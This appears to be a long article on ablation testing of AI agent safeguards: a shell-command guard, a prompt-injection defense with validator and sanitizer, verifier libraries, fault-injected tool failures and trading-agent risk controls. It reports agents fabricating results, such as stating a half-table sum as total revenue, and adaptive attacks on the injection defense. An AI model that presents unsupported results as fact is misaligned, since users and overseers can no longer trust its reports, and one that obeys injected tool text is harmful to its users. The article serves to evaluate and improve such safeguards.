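On the main test set of 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, dropping the GTFOBins rules lowered F1 (the score that combines missed attacks and false alarms) from 84.99 to 84.69, which amounts to one more missed command. A separate test set has 69 dangerous commands from the GTFOBins catalogue, all for programs that the GTFOBins rules don't cover. The researchers write that dropping the rules has a "larger" effect on this set but give no figure. The other published scores imply that CARE caught 41 of the 69 commands with all its rules. Dropping rules can only lower a command's risk score, so the loss could be anything up to 41 detections.

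The main set is skewed too, toward the ATT&CK rules. Of its 220 dangerous commands, 137 come from Atomic Red Team, a collection of attack tests labeled with ATT&CK techniques, and none come from GTFOBins. Dropping the ATT&CK rules on this set lost 17 detections and removed five of six false alarms. The two groups of rules may therefore differ less in value than the main set's results suggest. Liu and colleagues kept closely related commands from appearing in both the development and test data, but they acknowledge that the sources may still overlap.

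CARE's last stage slightly improved results on the main test set but let more commands through on another. When the risk score leads to "warn", a language model can judge the command and release it, unless the evidence against it is already strong. Without this judge, CARE blocks every "warn" command. On the main set, the judge released three commands, all harmless file transfers, which raised F1 from 84.99 to 85.64. Liu and colleagues then tested 600 commands that a language model had written in response to requests for attacks. With the judge, 52.50% of these commands passed the guard and ran successfully, compared with 37.33% without the judge and 74.83% with no guard.

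Based on those percentages, the judge released 92 of the 600 commands, and 91 of them ran. Liu and colleagues suspect that the judge was too lenient because the same model had written the commands. The judge also couldn't have helped on this test, because it can only release commands and the set contained no harmless ones. The result shows that the judge can let harmful commands through under attack, but weighing that against its benefit would require a set that also includes harmless commands.

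### A dialogue benchmark that supplied its own rules

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also retrieves rules, but uses them to write tests. An AI agent writes a *verifier*, a program that decides whether another agent completed a task. Task descriptions often leave out requirements, such as an airline's baggage policy, so the agent can search a library of 19,603 rules and build the relevant ones into its verifier. It also receives general principles for writing verifiers and a list of the evidence that will be available to the verifier.

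To score a verifier, Zhang and colleagues compare its verdicts with those of the benchmark's official checker. They use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts that match, and *p*ₑ is the share expected to match by chance, given how often each side's verdict is "pass". Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If the verifier returns no verdict, the calculation counts it as wrong.

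For example, suppose a verifier and the official checker each pass 40 of 100 attempts and agree on 90. By chance they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of them, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about 0.79. If they agreed on only 75, kappa would be about 0.48. These values are close to those on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service dialogues, where removing the rule library lowered kappa from 0.787 to 0.472. Each version ran only once, but two runs of the same version of another system differed by at most 0.083, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

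On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, kappa is 0.741 with or without the library. Veritas uses the library only if the verifier will see what the agent said and did, and on SWE-bench it sees only the repaired code. The two versions are therefore identical, and the paper reports the same run for both, so the result doesn't measure the library's effect. Two other benchmarks, in which the verifier compares pairs of written answers, do test it because the library was available there. Removing any one of Veritas's three additions changed the verdict on at most four pairs (of 75 on one benchmark and 51 on the other).

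The library's rules for τ²-bench came from the benchmark itself. The 77 airline rules are statements from other airline tasks, and the 698 banking rules are the titles of banking policy documents. In one test with a different coding agent, the customer wanted to use her full free baggage allowance. Without Veritas's additions, the verifier inferred from old bookings that she was allowed no free bags and rejected a correct booking. With the additions, the agent found a rule from another task that linked the allowance to her membership level, and its verifier accepted the booking. Zhang and colleagues had also designed Veritas on the 58 tasks they used for this comparison.

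The drop to 0.472 probably overstates what the library adds to a system built without it. The same coding agent scored 0.563 with none of the three additions, higher than the 0.472 it scored with only the other two. The library may partly correct problems that the other two cause, although a gap of 0.09 between single runs could also be noise.

### A safety check that ordinary tasks depend on

The validator in AgentSys affected task success most in ordinary use. AgentSys protects against prompt injection by keeping raw tool output, such as the text of an email, away from the main agent. A separate worker agent reads the output and returns only the fields the main agent asked for. If the worker tries to use another tool in a way that could change something, such as sending a message, the *validator* decides whether that fits the user's request. When it denies a call, a *sanitizer* strips the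 tool output of anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, removed these two parts separately and together:

| Version | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 64.36% | 0.78% |
| No validator, with every tool output sanitized | 50.85% | 0.18% |
| No sanitizer, so that a denied call ends the subtask | 57.66% | 1.54% |
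| Neither | 56.10% | 2.19% |

Removing the validator in the second version made the agent safer but less useful, because the sanitizer then cleaned everything. The sanitizer doesn't take the user's request into account, so if a user asks the agent to do what a colleague's email requests, it may delete the colleague's request as a suspicious instruction. In the full system, the validator prevents most of this damage because the sanitizer runs only after the validator denies a call. By the definition used so far, the validator is a load-bearing component, although its name suggests a safeguard.

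As with BARBICAN's arbitrator, the result depends on what replaces the missing part. The sanitizer normally runs only after a denial, so it would never run if a team deleted the validator and let every call through. In that case, shown in the last row of the table, ordinary task completion is 8 points lower than in the full system rather than 14, and attack success rises instead of falling.

It's less clear why that version does worse on ordinary tasks, since they contain no attacks. Perhaps the validator also catches some of the worker's ordinary mistakes and lets it try again. The difference could also be noise, since there were only 97 ordinary tasks. If the runs were independent, the standard error of a difference between two versions would be about 7 points.

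On tasks that did contain attacks, the agent completed 52.87% with the validator and 53.16% with the sanitizer cleaning everything. A team that measured task completion only under attack would have missed the validator's main contribution. These results come from GPT-4o mini, and the validator's contribution may be different with GPT-5.1, a newer model. Only 3.79% of attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded without any defense, and AgentSys lowered its ordinary task completion from 84.75% to 74.87%.

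### Who chose the second test set?

A test set is *matched* to a component if its designers chose the cases to suit what the component handles, or if both come from the same source. It is *independent* if the choice of cases had nothing to do with the component. The four systems differ in this respect:

| Part removed | Where it mattered little | Where it mattered more | Relation of the second set to the part |
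| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARE's GTFOBins rules | Main set: 0.30 points of F1 | GTFOBins commands: no figure | Matched: same catalogue, different programs |
| AnyS1's confidence gate | SOPBench: no change | ALFWorld: 55.2 points | Largely independent: an existing benchmark |
| Veritas's rule library | SWE-bench: library never used | τ²-bench: 0.315 of kappa | Matched: rules from the same benchmark |
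| AgentSys's validator | Task completion under attack: 0.3 points | Ordinary task completion: 13.5 points | Largely independent: ordinary tasks from an existing benchmark |

The evidence is strongest for the gate. Li and colleagues did not train the small model on any of the three benchmarks. For the results above, they set the gate's threshold using 50 practice runs on each benchmark, so that version had some exposure to ALFWorld. But a second version, whose threshold was based on 153 examples from unrelated procedures, also reached 95.5%. The gate also refers the right choices. On ALFWorld, the choices it left to the small model conflicted with the large model's in 3.8 of every 100 choices. If the same share had been referred at random, the figure would have been 16.0.

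A matched set mainly shows whether a component can do its job at all. If the refund agent's engineers write 50 requests that lead to payments above $500, the test will expose a cap mistakenly set at $1 million, but passing it wouldn't show much about how well the cap handles other kinds of fraud. Failing a matched set is strong evidence against a component, but passing is only weak evidence that the component is valuable in use. Tests with injected tool failures or market shocks have the same limitation, because experimenters choose those too.

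Matching is less of a problem when the component will have the same advantage in real use. A bank that deploys Veritas could fill the library with its own policies, much as Zhang and colleagues filled it with the benchmark's policies. Their result is reasonable evidence for that use, provided the policies don't contain the answers to the test tasks. It is much weaker evidence for the library's 18,828 finance and legal rules, because none of the benchmarks tested those domains.

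Attackers create the opposite problem by choosing cases that a defense handles badly. Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys against an attack written with knowledge of its design, and against another that a language model refined after each failure. Attack success rose from 0.78% to 1.43% under the first and 2.06% under the second. They did not repeat the removals under these attacks, so the validator's contribution against an informed attacker is unknown.

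When rules come from several sources, a team can remove the rules from one source at a time and run each reduced version on every test set. Liu and colleagues have three groups of rules and, besides the main test set, three collections of dangerous commands: GTFOBins, disguised commands and published exploits. They removed each group of rules but published the results only for the main set. If removing the GTFOBins rules lowered performance only on GTFOBins commands, those rules would add little beyond that catalogue. If it also lowered performance on the published exploits, that would show that the rules help against attacks from a source nobody used to write them. Without its judge, CARE takes less than half a millisecond per command, so running all these combinations would take only a few seconds.

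## Recovery modules tested with injected tool failures

An AI agent can fail when a tool it depends on fails, for example when a website does not respond or a database query returns only some of its rows. Many agents have recovery modules that retry the call, suggest another route or check the final answer. Most agent benchmarks assume that every tool works, so these modules would be mostly idle in an ablation study that used those benchmarks. Researchers therefore use fault injection. The ordering agent's developers injected faults into its internal layers, but here researchers inject them into a tool's responses and see whether the agent recovers.

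### How researchers make a tool fail

Suppose an agent has to add up the revenue in a sales database. A fault-injection test of that agent has four steps:

1. Choose a tool call, such as the first query to the sales table, so that every version of the agent meets the fault at the same point.
2. Alter or block the result. The query might return an error, or only half of the rows.
3. Set how long the fault lasts. A temporary fault can disappear when the agent retries, while a permanent one forces it to find another route or report failure.
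4. Compare the final result with the known correct one. The agent's own report isn't enough, because an agent that trusted bad data will usually report success.

Researchers also need to record whether the fault took effect. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected four kinds of fault into the tools of six models. Timeouts took effect in 99% of runs, but removing a particular tool did so in only 71%, because the agent never called that tool in the other runs. Including runs where the fault had no chance to act makes its average effect look smaller, but excluding them leaves a sample partly selected by the agents' own choices.

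Fault-free runs need repeating too, because their results vary. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run. This is within the normal variation, but it would look like serious damage if fault-free runs were assumed to match 100% of the time. Only removing a tool clearly lowered the figure, to 39.9%.

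### Nine faults and a monitor

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents on 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. They injected nine types of fault in 2,100 runs and classified each final answer as correct, an honest failure (the agent reported that it could not get the data, or gave no result) or a fabrication (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact).

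| Fault | When the agent retries | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete data | Incomplete again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
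| Login required | Fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Script ends with an error | Fails | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Fails | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Incomplete data caused by far the most fabrication. One agent received only half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the revenue, when the correct figure was $48,750. Agents that met a refusal such as "permission denied" were much more likely to admit failure. Kraishan similarly found that agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs where the tool returned a plausible wrong value.

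Kaynar and colleagues then added a "verification-first" monitor. Once an error has appeared, a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can advise the agent up to five times per run. When the agent submits its answer, ordinary code looks for the answer's main figures in the tool outputs and recalculates sums, averages and counts. A language model then checks only whether the agent answered the right question. If the answer fails a check, the agent gets one chance to revise it. An early version had asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

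| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Monitor without the final language-model check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

The two weakest agents, both Llama 3.1 models from 2024, answered correctly about 20 points more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 6.9 points less often but also answered correctly 5.7 points less often. The study doesn't describe a version without the step-by-step supervision, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the checks and how much from a stronger model's advice.

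The monitor helped least with incomplete data, the most harmful fault, where it lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs because no error triggered it. Recalculating the total in code doesn't help either when the code has the same half of the rows as the agent.

In another ablation, Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before each action. The share of correct answers barely changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Fabrication should therefore be reported separately, because a team that counted only correct answers would have concluded that the reasoning was useless.

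### The same safeguard with and without faults

Kaynar and colleagues also ran each version 90 times per agent without injected faults, but they published no results from those runs. The monitor responds to errors, so it probably does little in them, though agents cause some errors themselves, for instance by mistyping a file name, and the monitor sometimes vetoes correct answers. If tools fail in 1% of real runs, the monitor's gain of 10.7 points adds only about 0.11 points to the overall share of correct answers. Wrong vetoes in the other 99% of runs would outweigh that gain if they lowered the overall share by more, although a team might accept the loss to avoid fabrications.

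*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) does report both conditions, for software that carries out an agent's actions, such as updating a support ticket. The full version records each action before attempting it and gives it a fixed identifier so that the ticket system can ignore repeats. After a crash, a reconciliation step checks with the ticket system whether the action happened.

Without faults, the full version and three simpler ones each completed all 1,000 operations, but the full version ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest. An ordinary ablation would therefore have favored removing the safeguards. But when Xu injected crashes and duplicate requests, each simpler version repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials, while the full version never did.

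Removing only reconciliation caused no repeated actions, so a test that counted repeats would have given reconciliation a score of zero. Yet in all 100 trials where the software crashed just after acting, the version without reconciliation could not determine whether the action had happened, while the full version always could. But the full version marks an action as finished only if it has stored evidence, so when Xu made the evidence storage fail, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. These trials replayed 96 recorded model responses through a single implementation, so the rates may not carry over to other systems.

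### A verifier that visible errors don't need

The type of fault can decide whether a component appears to matter. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested a recovery system that detects a failure, classifies its cause, picks a matching remedy and verifies the result. They ran it on 100 simulated tasks and removed one part at a time:

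| Version | Success with visible faults |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 99.3% |
| No verifier | 99.3% |
| No classifier | 95.7% |
| No matching of remedies to causes | 95.7% |
| No activity log | 99.3% |

In these results, the verifier adds one call per task with no apparent benefit. Babu and Agrawal then made tools return plausible wrong values with no error message. The system still succeeded on every task with the verifier, but on only 82.4% without it. In the remaining 17.6% of runs, it returned a wrong answer without detecting the error. The verifier is therefore a safeguard against silent errors.

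Removing the classifier gave the same scores as removing the remedy matching on every published measure, not just success. Either removal probably disables the same path, because the system classifies a failure only to choose a remedy. Adding the two 3.6-point drops would therefore count one effect twice.

The verifier caught every wrong value in a simulation with fixed kinds of error, but a real verifier is unlikely to do so. In a small test with a live language model, the verifier raised success from 96.7% to 100%, a difference of one run in 30.

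### Advice that made an agent give up

A recovery module that sends the agent a message also gives it another turn, and the extra turn alone may help. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) therefore compared recovery advice with a neutral reminder. The agents worked in GitLab, a platform where software teams store files and track issues. They had to read files, create one issue, write a report and verify the result. The prompt supplied the text of the issue and the report, so the task tested whether an agent could carry out the steps. The grader inspected the files and issues in GitLab and checked that the agent had followed the required procedure.

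When an agent tried to stop with work unfinished, the neutral message offered it one more turn. The guided message listed the unfinished steps and added instructions. The main comparison had 1,944 planned runs, a third of which used an older form of advice. The other two thirds gave 216 matched pairs for each model:

| Model | Pairs with known outcomes | Change in success with advice | Range allowing for missing outcomes |
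| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 216 | −8.33 points | −8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 209 | 0.00 points | −3.24 to +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 188 | +1.06 points | −4.63 to +11.11 |

The last column gives the lowest and highest differences possible, depending on what the missing outcomes would have been. For the two GPT-4.1 models, these ranges include both harm and benefit, so the results are inconclusive.

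GPT-4o mini did better with the advice in 2 pairs and worse in 20. All 20 losses involved rate limits, where GitLab appears to refuse a request for a few seconds because too many have arrived. In each case, after receiving the advice, the agent made no further tool calls and reported that it could not finish. The advice ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." That instruction may have caused the agents to stop, but the experiment could not separate its effect from that of the rest of the message. In the fault-free runs, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 36 of 36 with either message, so an ordinary test would have shown no harm.

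Gupta later tested a revised system on GPT-4o mini in 624 runs with six related tasks. Every version now included automatic recovery, which retries certain failed calls by itself. The guided version also told the agent what had happened to its earlier requests and what to do next. The table shows how many of 24 runs per condition ended with the correct files and issues:

| Condition | Automatic recovery only | Plus neutral message | Plus guided message |
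| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Request never sent | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| Reply lost after the change was made | 16 | 18 | 24 |
| Reply lost, then outdated data | 18 | 19 | 22 |
| Rate limit | 24 | 24 | 23 (1 unknown) |
| Forged verification | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Burst of server errors | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Permission revoked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 192 | 135 | 142 | 161 |

Guided recovery gave 161 correct final states, compared with 142 for the neutral message, a gain of about 10 percentage points. All of the gain came from three conditions, where correct runs rose from 46 to 66 of 72, or by 28 points. The other five conditions could not improve because the agent already succeeded every time or could never succeed. Some of the gain may come from added information rather than the advice, since after a lost reply the guided message could include the number of an issue the agent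 had created without knowing it. Leaving out the issue numbers made almost no difference (47 correct runs of 48, against 46 with them), but the message still contained other information about earlier requests.

### When a stronger model leaves nothing to fix

A *ceiling effect* occurs when a system already does so well on a test that a helpful component can't raise its score. For a recovery module:

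largest possible gain = recoverable runs that fail without the module ÷ all runs

Gupta tested the revised system with three models, using 96 runs per version. In 12 of the 96, the agent lost its permission halfway and could not finish, which left 84 recoverable runs. With the neutral message, GPT-4o mini completed 72 of these, so better advice could add at most 12, and the guided message added 10. Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 84 with automatic recovery alone, so advice could not add any. GPT-6.1 Sol also completed every recoverable run whose outcome was known.

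The advice was unnecessary for those two models on those tasks, but the result does not show how the advice would perform on harder tasks. A team could avoid the ceiling by choosing faults that the agent sometimes fails to handle without the module. At a minimum, the team should report the number of recoverable failures, so readers can see how large the effect could have been.

Automatic recovery may have contributed to the ceiling as much as the models did. In a separate study with the earlier kind of advice, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 17 of 36 runs with bursts of server errors when it got the neutral message, and none of 36 when it got the guided one. With the newer automatic recovery, it completed all 12 such runs without any message. The two studies differ in their tasks and settings, so this comparison is rough. Gupta did not test the revised system with automatic recovery switched off, which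 would have measured the recovery's contribution directly.

### Could the agent have known?

An agent can notice a false tool result only if it sees something that contradicts the result. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) studies when that happens in customer-service tasks. In one injected fault, the agent asks an airline's system to change a reservation, and the system reports success but changes nothing. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again before telling the customer that the change went through.

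In 101 of 141 such runs, the agent relied on the false report:

- In 17 runs, it had already seen the unchanged reservation.
- In 27 runs, it saw the unchanged reservation only afterward.
- In 57 runs, it never saw it.

Only the 17 runs show an agent ignoring available evidence. In the other 84, the agent's mistake was that it had not checked first.

Small details of the interface can change these numbers. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, the number of runs in which agents saw the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to 0, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. Results also varied by model. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4 Pro never saw it in its 30 runs.

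An ablation of a module that looks for contradictions may be invalid if evidence of the fault never appears, because the module then has nothing to find and removing it changes nothing. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor may have had this problem with incomplete data. If the database had also returned its total number of rows, the monitor could have compared that total with the number of rows the agent received. A team should count the runs in which usable evidence appeared before the agent relied on the faulty output, and report the module's effect on those runs separately.

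Evidence isn't always enough for agents to catch a fault, though. In another test, He and colleagues changed the return date of a round trip. The outbound date in the same response still showed that something was wrong, but agents relied on the altered date in all 149 runs.

### Better-formed output, no successful decisions

The choice of metric can even reverse a finding. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, gave a three-stage pipeline 60 cases based on consumer complaints to a US financial regulator. One stage made a decision, the next audited it and the last handled escalations. All three used the language model GLM-5.2. Rahman ran each case with the original evidence and with three degraded versions. The first stage produced these results:

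| Evidence | Well-formed decisions | Successful decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Compressed, with details lost | 85.0% | 0% |
| Parts missing | 58.3% | 0% |
| Conflicting | 79.3% | 0% |

A decision counts as well-formed if software can read it and find all the required fields. The pipeline seemed to produce well-formed decisions more often when its evidence got worse. Rahman did not establish why, and the increase for missing evidence could be noise. The unusually low score with the original evidence also left a lot of room for improvement.

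The zeros could reflect appropriate caution as much as failure. A decision counted as successful only if it was well-formed and the model had marked its own judgment as valid. When required evidence is missing or conflicting, the model may be right not to mark its judgment as valid. Only an independent review of the decisions could distinguish caution from failure.

The later stages show why a test should measure detection and recovery separately. The audit stage flagged the degraded evidence in all 141 of its well-formed outputs, but the escalation stage recovered in none of its 112. An ablation scored by successful decisions would give both stages a value of zero on degraded evidence. The study did not test whether fetching the missing evidence or asking a person would have helped, so the escalation stage may have had no way to succeed. When recovery is impossible, as when GitLab revoked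 the agent's permission, the best available result is an honest report of failure, and the scoring should include a category for it.

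## Risk controls in trading agents, in calm markets and in shocks

Many safeguards do nothing in an ordinary test. Risk controls in a trading agent, such as a cap on how much of one stock it may hold, can look worse than useless, because they usually lower profits while prices rise. Investors accept that cost because the controls should limit their losses in a crash. An ablation in a calm market may therefore show the agent doing better without its controls. Studies of trading agents mostly rely on three measures:

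- *Return* is the percentage gain or loss over a period.
- *Drawdown* is the fall from a peak in the portfolio's value to a later low. Researchers usually report the largest one.
- The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return, often minus the interest on a safe investment, divided by the volatility (standard deviation) of returns.

### Thirteen configurations in a calm year

*CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents manage a simulated $1 million portfolio of large US stocks. In each round, an agent gathers data, analyzes it, chooses its holdings, trades and records lessons. Qu and Chen ran an ablation with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, using 13 configurations: the full agent, six versions each missing one module, four each missing a group of modules, and two with higher trading costs. Each run covered 26 two-week rounds from June 2025 to June 2026.

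The full agent had a Sharpe ratio of 2.26, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across repeated runs. Qu and Chen counted the effect of removing a component as real only if every run without it differed from the full agent by more than 0.42 in the same direction. No removal met that standard. Even an agent without news, macroeconomic data, memory, reflection and the optimizer scored slightly higher on average than the full one.

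All ten removals raised the average Sharpe ratio, by 0.09 to 0.66. That doesn't show the modules do harm, because all ten comparisons share one baseline, and an unlucky set of baseline runs would make every removal look good. The only clear effect came from the highest cost setting, which charged about 5% of the portfolio per round and led to a 75% loss. Qu and Chen attribute this to a badly calibrated cost model.

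They therefore based their verdicts on other measures:

| Module | What changed without it | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost modeling | Trading costs rose 10% | Keep |
| Systematic execution | Trading costs rose 18% (with cost modeling also off) | Keep |
| Memory | The agent kept no lessons, and its consistency score disappeared | Keep |
| Reflection | The agent no longer reviewed its decisions | Conditional |
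| Quantitative tools | The agent examined no new candidate stocks | Conditional |
| News, macroeconomic and asset-class data | Analysis became shallower | Optional in calm markets, keep for stress |
| Investment target and position limits | Nobody removed them on their own | Essential |

Some of these changes follow from the definitions. An agent without a reflection module writes no reflections, and only the memory module produces the consistency score, so removing that module eliminates the score without showing that the agent got worse. Qu and Chen also report that the agent's attention to informative signals fell to −0.01 when they removed the news, macroeconomic and quantitative modules together. But the same agent scored only 0.07 in their main experiment, and they acknowledge they can't distinguish values that small from zero.

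The claim that the position limits are essential is plausible but untested. The full agent's largest drawdown was 4.1%, compared with 8.9% for an index fund with almost the same Sharpe ratio. The drawdown stayed between 3.2% and 4.7% whichever optional modules were missing, so Qu and Chen attribute the smaller drawdown to the position limits. The stripped-down agent provides some support for this, since it did half as much analysis and proposed the largest trades, which the limits then trimmed. However, each agent also started with about 14 equally weighted stocks, while a few giant companies dominate the index. That difference alone might explain the smaller drawdown. Running the agent without the limits would help separate the two explanations.

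The test year contained no crisis. The index fund gained 27%, and the VIX, a measure of the volatility investors expect, exceeded 25 on only 7% of days. Qu and Chen point out that almost any reasonable portfolio of stocks would have done well. They advise keeping news and macroeconomic data for periods of stress, but the experiment could not test the argument behind this advice, which concerns the role of such data at a turning point.

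### When one crash decides the result

A *risk gate* trims or blocks trades that would exceed set limits. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, removed the gate from a rule-based agent that traded three simulated assets. Without the gate, the average return rose from 42.3% to 46.8% and the largest drawdown rose from 2.5% to 2.9%.

The simulated market rejected an average of 62.3 orders per run without the gate and 22.0 with it, presumably because the gate trimmed orders that would have been too large to fill. The rejections also limited what the ungated agent could buy, so they may have partly substituted for the gate.

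In a broader test on 120 simulated markets, the gate lowered returns by 4.5 points on average and reduced the largest drawdown by 1.5 points. That average covers 30 markets with crisis-level volatility and 90 calmer ones, so the benefit in the crises could be larger.

Xue also ran the rule-based agent on real prices for the S&P 500 index, bitcoin and ether:

| Period | Return with gate | Return without gate | Largest drawdown with gate | Largest drawdown without gate |
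| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021–2026 | 13.6% | 7.5% | 36.6% | 51.0% |
| 2021–2023 | −15.9% | −35.1% | 36.6% | 51.0% |
| 2022–2024 | 15.1% | 43.9% | 25.3% | 29.3% |
| 2023–2025 | 34.7% | 53.6% | 27.4% | 26.8% |
| 2024–2026 | 2.1% | 39.5% | 19.6% | 15.6% |

The gate raised return by 19 points in 2021–2023, which included the worst crash, and lowered it by 19 to 37 points in each of the other two-year periods. In the last two periods, it also didn't reduce the largest drawdown. A team would have kept the gate if it had tested the agent only on 2021–2023, but would probably have deleted it after testing only on 2024–2026. Over all five years, the gate raised return by 6 points, but that gain depends on one crash.

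Xue found that the gate similarly reduced returns when language models chose the trades. Over 52 weekly decisions, one model lost 30.6% with the gate and 16.6% without it, and another lost 10.3% with it and 8.9% without. However, the gate reduced their largest drawdowns by 2 to 4 points. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact differences mean little.

*TradingGroup* (Tian, Salim and Xue, 2025) tested an agent with two risk rules: a stop-loss rule, which sells after a large enough loss, and a take-profit rule, which sells after a large enough gain. The agent traded five stocks from October 2022 to April 2023. On Netflix, it earned 20.5% with the rules and 53.2% without them. Netflix shares rose 43% in that period, so the take-profit rule probably sold too early. The rules barely reduced risk. Annual volatility was 30% with them, and the published return and Sharpe ratio imply about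 32% without them.

On the other four stocks, Tian and colleagues report worse return and risk without the rules. Two of those stocks, Tesla and Coinbase, fell by more than half at one point. The rules may therefore be worth having across a mixed portfolio, although Netflix alone would have suggested the opposite. This evidence is limited because each stock provides only one price history.

### Three simulated shocks

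Researchers can't produce a real crash on demand, but they can simulate one. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, recorded how three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) traded in 108 market situations. They then placed up to 800 agents that followed those recorded decisions in a simulated market for one stock. Each run lasted one simulated hour, and each setting had 50 runs. The researchers tested three shocks:

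- A false news report reaches the agents. In a market without agents, the price falls by only 0.1%.
- A large investor sells steadily for ten minutes. Without agents, the price falls by 2.6%.
- A crash begins outside the agents, on the scale of the US "flash crash" of 2010. Without agents, the price falls by 9.2%.

They also tested three controls. The *fast path* is ordinary code that freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for a language model. *Hard limits* cap each agent's position and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A *source check* lets an agent act on news only if a second source confirms it.

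The table gives the average largest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Controls | False report | Large seller | Outside crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
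| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Without controls, the agents turned a harmless false report into a crash because many of them sold everything within the same few minutes. On average, their investors ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had held the stock, and 6.9% worse off in the outside crash.

The source check prevented the damage from the false report but had no effect on the other two shocks, in which the agents reacted to prices instead of news. The simulation guaranteed the check's success against the false report because no second source confirmed the report. When Wang and Saxena let the check fail for half of the agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

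Hard limits also show why ablations should test combinations of controls. On their own, hard limits kept the agents from deepening the outside crash. But adding them to the fast path changed none of the averages in the table, so removing only them from the full set would probably make them look useless, even though they are a backup in case the fast path fails.

The results also depend on the model. Luna agents did not trade on price changes alone, so in the second and third shocks the price fell just as far with controls as without them. Testing only Luna in those two shocks would have shown no effect from any of the controls. With 200 or 400 agents, the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs, because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and after the false report that average fell along with the price.

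A stop-loss made the crashes much worse. When agents sold automatically after the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of selling triggered the next. The hard limits avoid this by stopping an agent from trading instead of making it sell. A test on historical prices, such as the one for TradingGroup, can't show this danger, because recorded prices don't react to the agent's sales.

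Wang and Saxena repeated the shocks under 15 sets of assumptions about the market and the agents. The fast path and hard limits always kept the fall within 1.1 points of what it was without agents. The danger varied more across these assumptions. When 400 agents made decisions every four minutes, they caused a crash after the false report in every run, compared with 13% of runs when they made decisions at widely different intervals.

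The simulation favors controls that stop trading. The stock has a fixed true value, and other traders who know this value buy whenever the price falls below it, so an investor who holds on nearly always recovers. Wang and Saxena also tested true bad news that permanently lowered the value by 8%. The controls still helped, because without them the agents pushed the price well below the new value. But a real decline can continue for months. An agent that stopped trading early in one would keep its losing shares, and a fast path that looks for a sharp fall within one minute might never activate.

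### The cost of false halts

The fast path also stops trading in calm hours, because the agents' own trades sometimes move the price enough to trigger it. These false halts are the control's recurring drawback. Wang and Saxena measured them at two trigger levels, expressed in standard deviations of the price change over a calm minute. The table shows the average number of halts per calm hour with 400 agents. The figures in minutes are calculated as if each halt lasts the full ten minutes.

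| Model | Trigger at 3 standard deviations | Trigger at 5 standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 0.6 halts (6 minutes) | 0.2 halts (2 minutes) |
| Gemini | 2.4 halts (24 minutes) | 1.5 halts (15 minutes) |

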